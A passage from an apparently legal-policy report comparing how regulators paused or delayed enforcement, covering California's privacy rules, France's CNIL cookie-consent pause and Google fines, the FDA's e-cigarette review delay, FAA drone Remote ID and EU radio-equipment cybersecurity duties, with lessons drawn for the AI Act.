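The judges pointed out that businesses had other protection, because one of the new regulations lets the agency consider how long a requirement had been in effect before a violation and whether the business had tried in good faith to comply. The judges wrote that the agency "will consider" such facts, but the regulation uses the word "may". In the agency's own cases, Proposition 24 had also ended the 30 days that the 2018 law guaranteed businesses to fix violations. The agency now decides whether to allow them any time at all.

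### What a company can do about a late agency

The Act did impose one clear duty, to finish the rules by 1 July 2022. The appeal judges explained that a court can order an agency to do something that is overdue. Arguelles had not made such an order for the missing rules, and they sent the case back so that the trial judge could consider one.

This remedy is most useful early on. CalChamber could have sued on 2 July 2022, when the agency had not finished any regulations, but it waited nine months without explaining why. By then the agency had finished most of them. Even a prompt court order can't make a short-staffed agency write good rules much faster, and the penalty date stays the same while the agency works.

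CalChamber's members did fairly well in practice. The privacy agency never asked the appeal court to suspend the trial judge's order while the case was pending, so the order stayed in force until 9 February 2024, only seven weeks before it would have expired. CalChamber (2024) then asked the state's Supreme Court to take the case, still arguing that the measure contained an "express one-year period". According to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit to delay implementation of new data privacy regulations*, the court refused on 24 April 2024, after the year had ended.

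The appeal ruling restored the original enforcement date of 1 July 2023, so the agency could presumably also pursue violations from the seven months when the order had blocked enforcement. A company could reply that a judge had declared the new rules unenforceable at the time. That would be a decent argument under the fair notice test, but the appeal judges did not discuss it.

### France's regulator had given out-of-date advice

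French websites had guidance on cookies, but a change in the law made it wrong. Cookies are small files that a site stores on a visitor's device, and advertisers use many of them to follow people from site to site. French law requires the visitor's consent first. In 2013 the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), the French data protection authority, advised that a visitor who saw a cookie notice and kept browsing had consented. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applied from 25 May 2018, requires a clear positive act, such as clicking a button, so from that date a site that followed CNIL's advice was breaking the law.

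CNIL's *Online targeted advertisement*, an announcement published on 28 June 2019, set out a two-step plan. CNIL would withdraw the old advice in July and publish guidelines restating the law. After talks with publishers, advertisers and civil society, it would then issue a recommendation on practical ways to collect consent. Websites would have about a year to adapt, during which CNIL would still treat scrolling and further browsing as acceptable. In July, CNIL announced that this period would end six months after it published the recommendation, which it expected to do in early 2020.

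La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, had complained to CNIL about online marketing, as had others. Together with another association, Caliopen, it asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to cancel the plan. They also wanted CNIL to post a notice on its home page saying that continued browsing is not consent, and to pay €500 for each day it failed to do so. In August the court refused an urgent suspension of the plan, according to MLex's *French web publishers relieved as top court rejects activist push* (2019).

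CNIL first argued that the associations couldn't sue over press releases. The Conseil d'État (2019) disagreed in its ruling of 16 October, because the announcement was meant to influence how websites behaved and would have real effects on them and their users. Until then, such cases against regulators had generally been brought by companies, according to the legal commentary *Ne pas sanctionner, c'est encore administrer* (2019) ("Not punishing is still governing"). Because a pause does companies no harm, it matters that those who lose out from it can challenge it in court.

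The associations lost on the substance. The judges held that CNIL has wide discretion over when to use its power to punish. It may weigh how serious a breach is, when it happened, the context and the public interests in its care, and it may publish its intentions in advance. The court would therefore intervene only if CNIL had made an obvious error of judgement, and it found none for these reasons:

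- The purpose of the pause was to have every website complying by a set time, around the summer of 2020.
- Websites had to work out new technical ways of asking for consent, and CNIL was helping them do it.
- CNIL would go on checking the duties that had not changed.
- It could still punish particularly serious breaches of privacy during the pause.

The judges added that penalties would not have made websites comply any faster, but they cited no evidence for this, which makes it the weakest part of the ruling. The commentary calls the court's analysis questionable and objects that the GDPR had already given everyone two years to prepare, from 2016 to 2018. CNIL had in effect extended a period set by EU legislators, although the associations don't seem to have made this argument. The commentary also notes that CNIL and the associations agreed about the law. CNIL had stated in its July 2019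 guidelines that scrolling is not consent, so this part of the duty was already clear.

The change was that CNIL no longer recommended the opposite. A company that had followed its regulator's advice had a strong complaint against an immediate fine. I think that justifies some pause, but not obviously one this long.

The French ruling found that CNIL was allowed to wait for its own guidance, but it doesn't oblige any regulator to do so. A US court took a stricter view of a regulator's pause for e-cigarettes.

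### Pausing only what is new or unclear

CNIL did not suspend the cookie law as a whole. It sorted the duties roughly as follows:

| Duty | During the pause |
|---|---|
| Place no advertising cookies before the visitor consents | Enforced |
| Explain what the cookies are for, and let people withdraw consent easily | Enforced |
| Let visitors use the site even if they refuse | Enforced at first, then thrown into doubt by a court |
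| Don't treat scrolling or further browsing as consent | Paused |
| Make refusing as easy as accepting | Paused |

The Google case tested the line between the two groups. On 16 March 2020 CNIL's inspectors visited google.fr and found that it placed seven cookies on their device before they clicked anything. Google acknowledged that four were for advertising. The banner at the foot of the page offered the buttons "Remind me later" and "View now" and did not mention cookies. When the inspectors switched off personalised advertising, at least one advertising cookie kept working.

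Google argued that CNIL had given websites a year to adapt and could not punish it during that year. CNIL rejected this in the *Deliberation of the Restricted Committee n° SAN-2020-012 of 7 December 2020* (2020) and fined two Google companies a total of €100 million. The duties in question had not changed since 2011, and CNIL had already fined others for breaking them. It had treated Google's practices as unlawful in both its 2013 advice and its 2019 guidelines, and had announced in July 2019 that prior consent was among the duties that remained enforceable. The committee based the fine on the statute alone, so it didn't matter that the guidelines were new.

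The Conseil d'État upheld the fine, according to its *Advertising cookies*, citing Google's large profits from advertising cookies and its share of more than 90% of the search market. CNIL had estimated that Google's parent company made between €580 million and €640 million a year in net profit from France, so the fine was about a sixth of its annual profit there.

A regulator that pauses only the unclear duties can misjudge which ones are clear, as CNIL did. It had listed access for people who refuse cookies among the duties it would keep checking, and its July 2019 guidelines banned "cookie walls", which shut such people out. In June 2020 the Conseil d'État (2020) struck the ban from the guidelines, ruling that CNIL could not derive a blanket prohibition from the requirement of free consent alone. A publisher that had hurried to take down its cookie wall may have lost advertising income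 unnecessarily.

### The end of the pause

The pause was to end around the summer of 2020 but lasted until the end of March 2021. CNIL released its draft recommendation for comment in January 2020, had to adjust the guidelines after the June ruling, and published the final texts on 1 October. The six months ran from that date, as CNIL announced in *Cookies et autres traceurs* (2020). The judges had accepted the pause expecting it to end in 2020. When it ended, the GDPR had applied for almost three years.

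The later fines concerned the duty to make refusing cookies as easy as accepting them. CNIL checked google.fr and youtube.com on 1 June 2021, two months after the pause ended. A visitor could accept all cookies with one click but needed at least five to refuse them. On 31 December, CNIL fined Google €150 million. It had fined Facebook €60 million the day before, according to Data Protection Report's *Rejecting cookies should be as easy as accepting cookies* (2022). DW's *France fines Google, Facebook over cookies* (2022) reported that both companies had three months to change their sites.

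Google objected that no law required refusing to be as easy as accepting, and that CNIL itself had not drawn that conclusion for years. The objection has some merit, because the wording of the law had not changed since 2018. CNIL answered in the *Deliberation of the restricted committee No. SAN-2021-023 of 31 December 2021* (2021) that consent must be free, and that it isn't free if the site makes one answer much harder to give than the other. CNIL had published this reading in July 2019, and the Conseil d'État had approved it in June 2020. CNIL had also written to Google in February 2021 that the company should put an "I refuse" button next to "I accept".

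Google also complained that CNIL had fined it straight away, after first sending formal notices to about sixty other organisations. The February letter weakens that complaint, because by June 2021 Google had known CNIL's reading for nearly two years and had received it in writing, which is more notice than General Electric got from the EPA. The pause made the eventual fine easier to defend. The inspection took place after the pause, so nobody had to decide the harder question of whether CNIL could fine a website for what it had done during the pause.

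The wait harmed visitors to French websites. CNIL cited figures from Commanders Act, a marketing technology company, in which the share of people consenting on computers fell from 70% to 55% in April and May 2021, once sites had to ask explicitly. If that drop is typical, sites had been counting about 15 in every 100 visitors as agreeing to something they would refuse when properly asked. One company's data can't establish the true number, and the figure doesn't include people who gave up and clicked "accept".

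CNIL says that hundreds of thousands of websites added a way to refuse. That fits the court's belief that a deadline would work without immediate penalties, though the threat of fines once the pause ended presumably helped. Two of the largest companies still did not comply.

CNIL could sort the duties largely by how old they were, because it had been enforcing cookie rules for years. Under a new law such as the AI Act, every duty is new, so a regulator would have to sort them by how clear they are. The ranking company could then be fined for clear failures, such as keeping no records, from the date the duty applies, but not for choosing the wrong limit on the age gap until six months after the standard comes out.

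California's agency did something similar when it promised to leave its three unfinished subjects alone while enforcing the other twelve.

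## E-cigarettes in the United States: a long delay and what happened during it

CNIL and California's privacy agency each paused part of a law and kept enforcing the rest. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also regulates tobacco, went further by pausing the central requirement of a tobacco law for nearly every e-cigarette then on sale, while teenagers were taking them up quickly. Doctors and health charities sued the agency for waiting too long. After the wait ended, manufacturers sued it for not telling them what it wanted.

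### The duty and its moving deadline

An e-cigarette uses a battery to heat a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a vapour. Smokers who switch to it avoid the tar in cigarette smoke, but people who have never smoked can become addicted to the nicotine. The liquids come in thousands of flavours, many of them fruit, sweets or desserts.

Under the Tobacco Control Act of 2009, a company needs FDA authorisation to sell any tobacco product that was not on the US market on 15 February 2007. For most e-cigarettes, the company must prove that the product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA has 180 days to decide, and it has to weigh the smokers who would quit because of the product against the non-smokers who would start using it. The Act doesn't set a number for either group, so the test is about as open-ended as "acceptable" risk in the EU's AI Act.

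The Act at first covered only cigarettes and a few similar products. In May 2016 the FDA extended it to about 25,000 more, including e-cigarettes and cigars. When the change took effect on 8 August 2016, nearly every e-cigarette in the shops became unlawful. The FDA promised not to act against those already on sale while their makers applied, but set an end date because waiting indefinitely could put young people at risk.

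Then the deadline began to move:

| Who set it | Full applications due | How long a product could stay on sale after applying |
|---|---|---|
| FDA rule, May 2016 | 8 August 2018 | One year |
| FDA guidance, May 2017 | 8 November 2018 | One year |
| FDA guidance, August 2017 | 2022 | Until the FDA decided |
| Court order, July 2019 | 12 May 2020 | One year |
| Court order, April 2020 (because of the pandemic) | 9 September 2020 | One year |

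The guidance of August 2017 made the largest change. It left the duty date at August 2016 but moved the penalty date back, to give companies more time and to let the FDA write regulations on what an application must contain, set standards for some products and publish more advice. It also dropped the one-year limit on review, so an unreviewed product could stay on sale indefinitely if the FDA was slow.

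The pause didn't cover e-cigarettes launched after 8 August 2016. The FDA sent warning letters about some of them, including liquids called "Cereal Treats Loopz" and "Heavy Custard Unicorn Cake".

### The doctors' lawsuit

The American Academy of Pediatrics sued in 2018 with the American Heart Association, the American Lung Association, several other health groups and five doctors. Since nobody had ordered them to do anything, they first had to show that the delay had harmed them. They argued that reviews would have produced public information about what the products contain and how they affect people. The Academy had spent about 2,000 hours on e-cigarettes since the guidance came out, partly to make up for the lack of reviews. Judge Paul Grimm of the federal trial court in Maryland accepted this argument in *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Food and Drug Administration* (2019).

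The FDA's main defence was enforcement discretion. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners awaiting execution asked the FDA to act against the use of certain drugs for lethal injections, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that judges normally can't review such a refusal, because an agency has to decide which violations are worth its time and which cases it is likely to win. But the Court noted a possible exception for a general policy so extreme that it amounts to "an abdication of its statutory responsibilities".

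Grimm thought the FDA's policy fitted the exception because it covered a whole group of products instead of individual ones. The agency had announced that it would not enforce the requirement against any product in the group for five years or more. Grimm wrote that this gave manufacturers "a holiday from meeting the obligations of the law", and he compared it to a prosecutor declaring that nobody would be charged with a certain crime for a while.

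He also relied on the wording of the Act, which says that the FDA "shall" decide on applications within 180 days and forbids sales without authorisation. The FDA answered that "shall" appears throughout American law and has never obliged agencies to pursue every violator. Grimm agreed, but reasoned that "shall" would have no effect if it allowed the agency to pursue none. Congress had also written a grace period into the Act for the products it covered from the start, but not for products added later.

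Grimm also objected to how the FDA had issued the guidance. American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments before adopting it. Grimm treated the guidance as a rule because it in effect rewrote the Act's deadlines, and the FDA had not taken those steps. He cancelled the guidance on 15 May 2019.

### Where discretion ends

A regulator uses ordinary discretion when it learns that our forty-person company finished its risk records a month late and decides not to pursue it. But if it announces that it will not check any hiring software for five years, it has suspended the law, at least on Grimm's reasoning.

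The cases in between are harder. The FDA's original pause of 2016 also covered a whole class of products, and the health groups accepted that the agency could allow some delay. The FDA had consulted the public on that pause and limited it to three years. Grimm didn't say how long a pause may last before it becomes a suspension, but he wrote that even a reasonable five-year delay would have needed public consultation. In July 2019 he summarized his ruling as a finding that the FDA had skipped that consultation. The ruling is therefore stronger authority against an unannounced, open-ended pause than against pauses in general. It also comes from a single trial judge, so other courts don't have to follow it.

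The French court that upheld CNIL's pause on cookies ruled on a milder case, because CNIL kept enforcing the older duties and expected to finish in about a year.

Cancelling the guidance exposed every product to enforcement at once, because the earlier deadlines had already passed. The health groups asked for a new application deadline of 120 days. The FDA wanted to choose its own timetable but offered ten months as a fallback, saying that a shorter deadline could clear e-cigarettes from the market and send former smokers back to cigarettes. In his July order in *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Food and Drug Administration* (2019), Grimm set the deadline at ten months and let products stay on sale for up to a year after a timely application. He also let the FDA exempt products for good cause, case by case.

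The judge who had condemned the FDA's pause therefore ordered a shorter one that, unlike the FDA's, set an end date for both sides.

### Could companies have applied without the rules?

Industry groups told Grimm they could not complete their applications without further formal guidance. The FDA disagreed, although it had delayed the deadline partly to write such rules. It said that the Act listed the basic contents of an application and that companies could call the agency for advice. It had published draft guidance for e-cigarettes in May 2016 and finalised it in June 2019. Since 2013 it had authorised more than a thousand tobacco products under the Act alone.

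That last figure includes 1,070 cases in which the company had shown that its product was much the same as one already sold in February 2007, which few e-cigarette makers could do. Only 12 authorisations came from the full application that most e-cigarettes needed.

Grimm found a "shockingly low rate of filings" and thought that companies would use every means of delay unless they faced a deadline. He had written in May that if they had put off preparing, the hardship was their own doing. The low rate is some evidence that many companies used the pause to keep selling rather than to gather data, although a small firm could reasonably hesitate to pay for studies before knowing which ones the FDA would accept.

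### Teenage vaping during the delay

The National Youth Tobacco Survey measures each year how many American students have used tobacco products in the past 30 days. About 12% of high-school students had used e-cigarettes in 2017 and about 28% in 2019. Federal officials quoted by Grimm put the rise from 2017 to 2018 alone at more than 75%, which implies about 21% in 2018.

High-school use then fell to 10.0% in 2023 and 7.8% in 2024 (Jamal, Park-Lee and colleagues, *Tobacco Product Use Among Middle and High School Students*, 2024). The 2025 figure, from the FDA's *National Youth Tobacco Survey* page, combines high schools with middle schools, where fewer pupils vape, so it needs a separate column. Science News' *Drop in vaping drives tobacco product use by U.S. youth* (2024) gives the combined rates for 2019 and 2024.

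| Year | High school | Middle and high school combined |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 12% | – |
| 2018 | about 21% | – |
| 2019 | about 28% | 20% |
| 2023 | 10.0% | – |
| 2024 | 7.8% | 6% |
| 2025 | – | 5.2% |

The American Lung Association, one of the groups that sued, says in *Federal Judge Rules FDA Acted Illegally in Delaying Required Review of E-Cigarettes* that Grimm found the delay had played a role in the rise. Grimm wrote, a little more carefully, that the guidance "exacerbates the situation" and had "arguably" given companies time to get young people addicted.

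The survey can't show how much of the rise the delay caused. New products and marketing also drove it. Juul had become one of the most popular brands among school pupils. The FDA told the court there was substantial evidence that manufacturers had aimed sweet flavours and advertising at young people.

The dates also weaken the case for blaming the guidance of August 2017. Under the earlier timetable, a company that applied by November 2018 could have kept selling until November 2019. Pupils answered the 2019 survey that spring, so much of what they were using could still have been on sale without the long delay. The delay may have mattered in other ways, because without it some companies would have missed the 2018 deadline and had to stop selling, and others might have dropped their sweetest flavours before applying to the FDA. The survey cannot show how large those effects were.

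The fall since 2019 is also hard to interpret. It began around the time the court's deadline took effect, which fits the health groups' argument. But officials credit higher prices, public education, age limits and tougher enforcement against sellers, according to KSL's *Teen smoking and other tobacco use drop to lowest level*. Only about a third of those approached took part in the 2024 survey, which adds some uncertainty to the figures.

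The FDA probably chose a bad time to pause enforcement. It had warned in 2016 that an indefinite pause could harm young people, but a year later it adopted a pause with no end date for review. A regulator can't know beforehand whether harm will stay level while it pauses a law.

### Millions of applications and no final rule

The court's deadline then left the FDA too little time. By 9 September 2020, more than 500 companies had applied to sell more than 6.5 million products, most of them variations in flavour and strength. The FDA would have had to decide on nearly 18,000 a day to finish within the year that Grimm allowed.

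The FDA proposed a rule on the contents of applications in 2019 but did not adopt the final version until 5 October 2021, almost 13 months after the applications were due. It had begun refusing applications that August, and its first wave of refusals covered 320 companies and about 1.2 million products. In a September 2026 lawsuit, Altria (2026), a tobacco company with its own products in the queue, says that the FDA faces a backlog of millions of applications.

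Two small manufacturers, Triton and Vapetasia, had applied on the last permitted day for permission to sell liquids with names such as "Killer Kustard Blueberry". The FDA refused because they had not shown that their flavours benefited adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured products did.

Suppose, for example, that 10 of every 100 smokers who try a tobacco-flavoured e-cigarette give up cigarettes. If a blueberry one also gets 10 to quit, it offers adults no added benefit to offset any extra teenagers it attracts. If it gets 16 to quit, the company can weigh the six additional quitters against those teenagers. To show such a difference, the FDA wanted a randomised trial, a study that followed the same users over time, or equally reliable evidence.

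The companies said the FDA had changed its demands after they applied. At a public meeting in 2018, the agency had said it required "no specific studies". Its guidance had let applicants choose which products to compare theirs with. In 2020 it had announced it would concentrate on flavoured cartridges, while Triton and Vapetasia made bottled liquid for refillable devices. It had also called marketing plans, which explain how a company will keep a product away from minors, "critical" to its review, but then decided not to read them "for the sake of efficiency".

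An internal FDA memo from July 2021 made the complaint look stronger. It called the lack of a randomised trial or long-term study a "fatal flaw" that would probably lead to the application being refused.

In January 2024, ten of the sixteen Fifth Circuit judges who heard the case sided with the companies. Judge Andrew Oldham (2024) wrote for the majority that the FDA had sent manufacturers on "a wild goose chase".

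### The Supreme Court sides with the FDA

The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that decision on 2 April 2025, in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). American agencies may change their policies if they acknowledge the change, give good reasons and consider those who relied on the old policy. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the Court that the FDA had not changed its position on three of the four points.

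The agency had never promised to accept any particular evidence from studies, and it had warned that reviews of existing research provided weaker support. Both companies relied on such a review, which concluded that there was too little evidence to say whether flavours help people stop smoking.

Alito conceded that the FDA had never explicitly told applicants to compare fruit flavours with tobacco flavours, but he thought the demand followed naturally from its stated worries about flavours and young people. The companies had tried to make the comparison in their applications, which suggested that they had understood. As for devices, the 2020 guidance had also listed other products likely to appeal to minors.

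The justices accepted the FDA's assurance that it had not used the "fatal flaw" memo, because courts presume that agencies act properly unless there is strong evidence of bad faith.

Alito still described an agency "feeling its way toward a final stance" that was "unable or unwilling" to say precisely what it needed. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but not with this description, and thought the FDA had reasonably left companies some flexibility. The FDA won partly because it had been so vague. ExxonMobil escaped most of its fine because its regulator had published a definite method and the company had followed it. An agency that reads the two rulings together might conclude that publishing nothing definite is safer, which would be bad for anyone trying to comply.

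The case also differs from the rulings on fines. The FDA had refused permission to sell, and under the Act it was for the companies to prove their case, so doubt about the evidence counted against them. The justices did not decide whether the FDA had met the fair notice test that applies to penalties. They left several other questions open:

- whether the FDA should have consulted the public before adopting its comparison test
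- whether refusing a company without clear notice can violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process
- whether the limits on changing policy apply to non-binding guidance, which the Court assumed because neither side disputed it, as The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) points out
- whether the unread marketing plans made any difference, a point on which the FDA no longer denied its error and which went back to the Fifth Circuit

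### A test adopted without consultation

On 19 August 2026, the Fifth Circuit held in seven joined cases, including one brought by the e-liquid maker NicQuid, that the comparison test was a binding rule and that the FDA should have proposed it publicly first. The court pointed to the internal memos and to the FDA's steady refusal of applications without the comparison, according to *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication* (2026), a post on Continuum of Risk, the blog of the law firm that represented the manufacturers.

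The FDA maintains that it judges each product separately. In 2026 it authorised flavoured products made by Glas and cited the authorisation in another case as proof. The manufacturer in that case replied that Glas had submitted a comparison study, so its success did not show that the FDA would accept any other kind of evidence (FDA Law Blog, 2026).

The August ruling cancelled the refusals but didn't authorise the products. The FDA may still ask for comparisons if it adopts the test properly, and it can reconsider the applications in some other lawful way. A manufacturer that wins its case over notice still can't lawfully sell its liquid until the agency authorises it.

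The ruling also casts doubt on one reason for the long delay. The FDA had put off the deadline partly to write a rule on what applications must contain, and it consulted the public on that rule. If the comparison test never went through consultation, the rule can't have contained it. A company that had waited for the final rule before applying would not have found in it the requirement that decided most of these cases.

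### Too long a pause and too little notice

The health groups and the manufacturers won their cases on much the same ground. The FDA did not consult the public when it relaxed the law for a whole industry in 2017 or, at least in the Fifth Circuit's view, when it later tightened its demands on flavoured products. A public proposal would have let the health groups object to an unlimited review period and let the manufacturers learn about the comparison before they applied.

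The long pause did little for either side. E-cigarette makers had four years between the duty date and the final deadline, more than most companies get under the AI laws. If the FDA had announced in August 2017 the comparison it applied in August 2021, they would have had three years to run trials. The agency may not have known in 2017 what it would need, since its understanding of flavours developed as teenagers moved from one device to another. But in that case it had little basis for choosing a 2022 deadline, and a shorter pause limited to the least risky products would have exposed fewer teenagers while it learned what to require.

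## Drone identification and connected radio devices: short delays tied to one missing standard

The FDA's pause on e-cigarettes lasted for years and, for products awaiting review, had no end date. Two other regulators each waited for something specific and set an end date in advance. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) held back penalties over drones that did not broadcast their identity. The European Commission postponed cybersecurity duties for radio equipment that connects to the internet, such as baby monitors and smart watches.

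| | US drone makers | US drone pilots | EU radio equipment makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was missing | A method accepted by the FAA | Add-on transmitters and approved flying sites | Harmonised standards |
| Original duty date | 16 September 2022 | 16 September 2023 | 1 August 2024 |
| What the regulator moved | Penalties only, case by case | Penalties only, case by case | The whole duty |
| End of the delay | 16 December 2022 | 16 March 2024 | 1 August 2025 |
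| Other lawful option | Submit a method of their own to the FAA | Buy a new drone or fly at an approved site | Assessment by an independent body |

### Drone makers could not comply without a method

Under the FAA's Remote ID system, a drone broadcasts a unique identifier, its position and the position of its pilot or take-off point over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so that the authorities can find whoever is flying it.

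The rule, which the FAA published on 15 January 2021, set precise performance requirements. For example, a drone has to report its position to within 100 feet and send a message every second, according to ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), an FAA-funded study. An engineer can check those figures without further explanation. But manufacturers also had to follow an FAA-accepted "means of compliance", which is a documented way of meeting and testing the requirements. Until the FAA accepted one, no manufacturer could comply, however well its drones worked.

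Manufacturers could submit their own methods of complying, but the one the FAA accepted in time came from ASTM International, a private standards body. ASTM submitted its standard on 13 May 2022, almost 16 months after the rule came out. The FAA (2022) accepted it on 11 August as a means of complying, but "not the only means". Manufacturers then had 36 days until their deadline.

The FAA also added to the standard because it thought ASTM's requirement that makers hide certain items from users did not do enough to prevent tampering (Chemical Facility Security News, *FAA Announces MOC for UAS Remote Identification*, 2022). A company that had built its product to ASTM's text alone therefore still had work to do in August.

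Eight days before the deadline, the FAA announced that it might not act against manufacturers for breaches up to 16 December. It explained in its Federal Register notice, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2022), that it had accepted the standard late. Some manufacturers had already declared compliance, and the FAA expected those that had helped write the standard to need less time than others.

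The fair-notice argument is unusually strong here. A company with a duty to keep risk "acceptable" can at least try to meet it, but a drone maker had no lawful way to meet this duty until the standard was accepted in August 2022. The leniency ended four months later, which was a short time to design, test and declare a new product, though the results the product had to achieve had been public since January 2021.

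### Pilots waited for a part

The rule gave pilots a year longer than manufacturers to comply. Pilots could buy a drone with Remote ID built in, attach a small transmitter called a broadcast module to an older drone, or fly only at sites the FAA had approved for drones without Remote ID.

The late standard also delayed production of modules, which had to follow an accepted method too. This delay probably contributed to the shortage a year later, although the FAA did not make that connection. The FAA had given manufacturers three extra months without moving the pilots' deadline, which shortened the year planned for getting equipped drones and modules into shops.

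By late August 2023, 261,143 commercial operators and 328,372 hobbyists had no Remote ID equipment, according to the FAA's *Enforcement Policy Regarding Operator Compliance Deadline for Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2023). Modules were scarce and expensive. Some existing drones needed only a software update, but their makers had not released it. The FAA's own backlog was part of the problem, since it had approved 412 flying sites and still had 1,206 applications to review.

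The FAA signed the policy on 12 September, four days before the deadline. It offered enforcement discretion for breaches up to 16 March 2024 because it expected modules, software updates and approved sites to become easier to get within six months. The policy did not compensate pilots who had already paid a high price for a module.

### What a pilot had to show

The policy did not require pilots to apply for relief, and it did not name any document that would qualify them for it. The FAA promised only to consider "all circumstances", particularly the supply and cost of modules and the delay in approving sites, and stated that the policy created no legally enforceable rights.

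The FAA's *Remote ID Announcement Talking Points v1* (2023) stressed that the compliance date had not moved and that anyone with a working Remote ID drone still had to broadcast. An FAA official told a webinar that the relief was for operators making their best effort, and that they should order equipment immediately (McNabb, *FAA Clarifies Remote ID Deadline Extension*, 2023). DroneDJ's *Drone Remote ID enforcement delay is ‘discretionary’* (2023) quotes Brendan Schulman, formerly head of policy at the drone maker DJI, who thought that a pilot who could comply by updating software had no excuse.

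Those statements suggest how the FAA would have treated pilots it stopped in December 2023:

| Pilot's situation | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Ordered a module in August and is still waiting | No penalty |
| Flies at a club site whose application the FAA has not reviewed | No penalty |
| Owns a drone that needs a software update its maker has not released | No penalty |
| Has not installed an update that is available | Possible penalty |
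| Never looked for a module | Possible penalty, though the FAA might not bother |

An order confirmation or a copy of the site application would have been sensible evidence, though a pilot couldn't be sure it would be enough. The test was still easy to understand, and it let the FAA act against people who could comply but chose not to. A complete pause on penalties would have prevented that.

### Compliance after March 2024

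The FAA (2024) let the policy expire on schedule and warned that pilots could now face fines or lose their certificates. But until January 2026 it usually dealt with careless drone operators without penalties if they were willing and able to comply, according to its *Settlement Policy for Small Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Cases*. The agency's 2026 forecast nevertheless describes the rule as "fully enforced" since 16 March 2024.

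ASSURE reported that in April 2025, owners had listed Remote ID equipment on about 50% of commercial drone registrations and 31% of recreational ones. About 317,000 recreational registrations had none listed, only 3% fewer than the 328,372 unequipped hobbyists in August 2023. People giving up the hobby could account for that entire fall, because the recreational register shrank by more than 2,000 a month in 2024, according to the FAA's forecast.

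These figures don't give a rate of breaches, because hobbyists who fly only at approved sites need no equipment and some registered owners no longer fly. But a drone with equipment on its registration may not be broadcasting. ASSURE placed sensors near airports to study drone traffic, but they could detect only drones that were broadcasting, so they missed the pilots who were breaking the rule. New York City's regulator had a similar problem with employers that gave applicants no notice.

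Manufacturers had problems too. In February 2024, 14 months after the leniency period for manufacturers ended, the drone-detection company SkySafe checked several brands. According to ASDNews (2024), it rated Skydio "Fully Ready", found minor issues with DJI and major flaws with Autel, and judged SwellPro, EXO and Yuneec "Not Compliant". SkySafe sells detection equipment, so it has an interest in drones that broadcast properly, but a missing signal is fairly easy to verify.

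The aviation lawyer Jonathan Rupprecht looked at a narrower group in December 2025, searching one of the FAA's registers for drones from the four makers he deals with most often. Of 7,459 registrations, 4,612 (about 62%) appeared not to comply. Only 18 of the drones without a recognised built-in Remote ID number had a module's number on the registration. Rupprecht Law attributes this largely to buyers who assume that the manufacturer has handled everything, and suggests that the FAA check for Remote ID before it approves a model for such work.

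The six-month delay is hard to blame for all of this. ASSURE's researchers thought it might encourage operators to put off buying equipment, but did not measure this. Most of the poor results date from a year or more after the delay ended, when equipment was no longer an obvious obstacle and the FAA was still treating most careless pilots leniently. The FAA has since become stricter. DroneXL (2026) reported that the agency imposed fines of $1,771 to $36,770 over 18 drone operations. However, the FAA's chief counsel described the targets broadly, as operators who ignore safety rules or fly without authorisation, so it is unclear how many of the 18 involved a failure to broadcast.

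The delay probably did the public little harm, because the police could not yet make much use of the signals. GAO's *Drones* (2024), an audit for Congress published three months after the delay ended, found that the state, local and tribal police forces GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID. They also lacked immediate access to the FAA's registration records, which they need to identify a drone's owner from its number. By January 2026, the FAA had built a system for sharing those records.

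### Cybersecurity duties for connected devices

The EU's Radio Equipment Directive of 2014 covers almost anything that sends or receives radio signals, including phones, routers and toys with Bluetooth. The Commission could activate some of its requirements later for particular types of product. It did so in Delegated Regulation 2022/30, published in January 2022, which added three cybersecurity duties from 1 August 2024:

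- Internet-connected equipment must not harm networks or misuse their resources in a way that causes "unacceptable degradation of service".
- Equipment that handles personal data, including toys, childcare devices and wearables, must protect it.
- Internet-connected equipment that lets people transfer money must help to protect them from fraud.

The wording is about as open-ended as the AI Act's "acceptable" risk. In August 2022 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, which also write the AI standards, to supply the detail. The two bodies needed more time than the Commission had allowed, so in 2023 it postponed the start to 1 August 2025. As with the high-risk AI rules, this delayed the duty as well as the penalties. The directive's older requirements on safety and radio interference stayed in force.

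### What EN 18031 added

CEN and CENELEC published the standard, EN 18031, in August 2024, the month the duties were originally due to begin. It has three parts, one for each duty. Each part lists security functions, such as access control, software updates and encrypted communication. Decision trees help the manufacturer work out whether its device needs each function and whether its version is good enough.

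The manufacturer of a baby monitor with a camera has to ask who can view the pictures and how the monitor checks that a viewer is a parent. It can't ship every monitor with the same password. The standard still leaves room for judgement, because the answers depend partly on where people will use the device and what could go wrong there.

The Commission cited all three parts of the standard in the Official Journal on 30 January 2025, but withheld the presumption of conformity in some cases. A device that lets users go without a password doesn't get the presumption on that point. Toys and childcare devices get it only if parents can control access. For equipment that handles money, the Commission considered none of the standard's methods for securing software updates sufficient by itself.

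The FAA had faced a similar choice when it found the protection against tampering in ASTM's standard too weak. Both regulators accepted an imperfect standard and dealt with the weak parts separately, which was quicker than sending it back to the committee. The FAA made its additions part of the accepted method. The Commission let manufacturers choose between designing around the restrictions and going to an outside assessor.

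### Independent assessment as a substitute

The outside assessors, called notified bodies, are testing and certification organisations designated by national authorities. Many are private companies. A notified body can examine a device's design and issue a certificate, or approve and monitor the manufacturer's quality system.

Under the Radio Equipment Directive, a manufacturer that fully applies the cited standards may check its own product and declare that it complies. If the standards don't exist, or the manufacturer doesn't fully apply them, it must use an independent assessor, called a notified body, for the requirements concerned. Without the postponement, device manufacturers could still have complied, unlike drone makers, who lacked the method they needed. But from August 2024 until the standards were cited six months later, every manufacturer of the devices covered would have needed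 a notified body for every new design.

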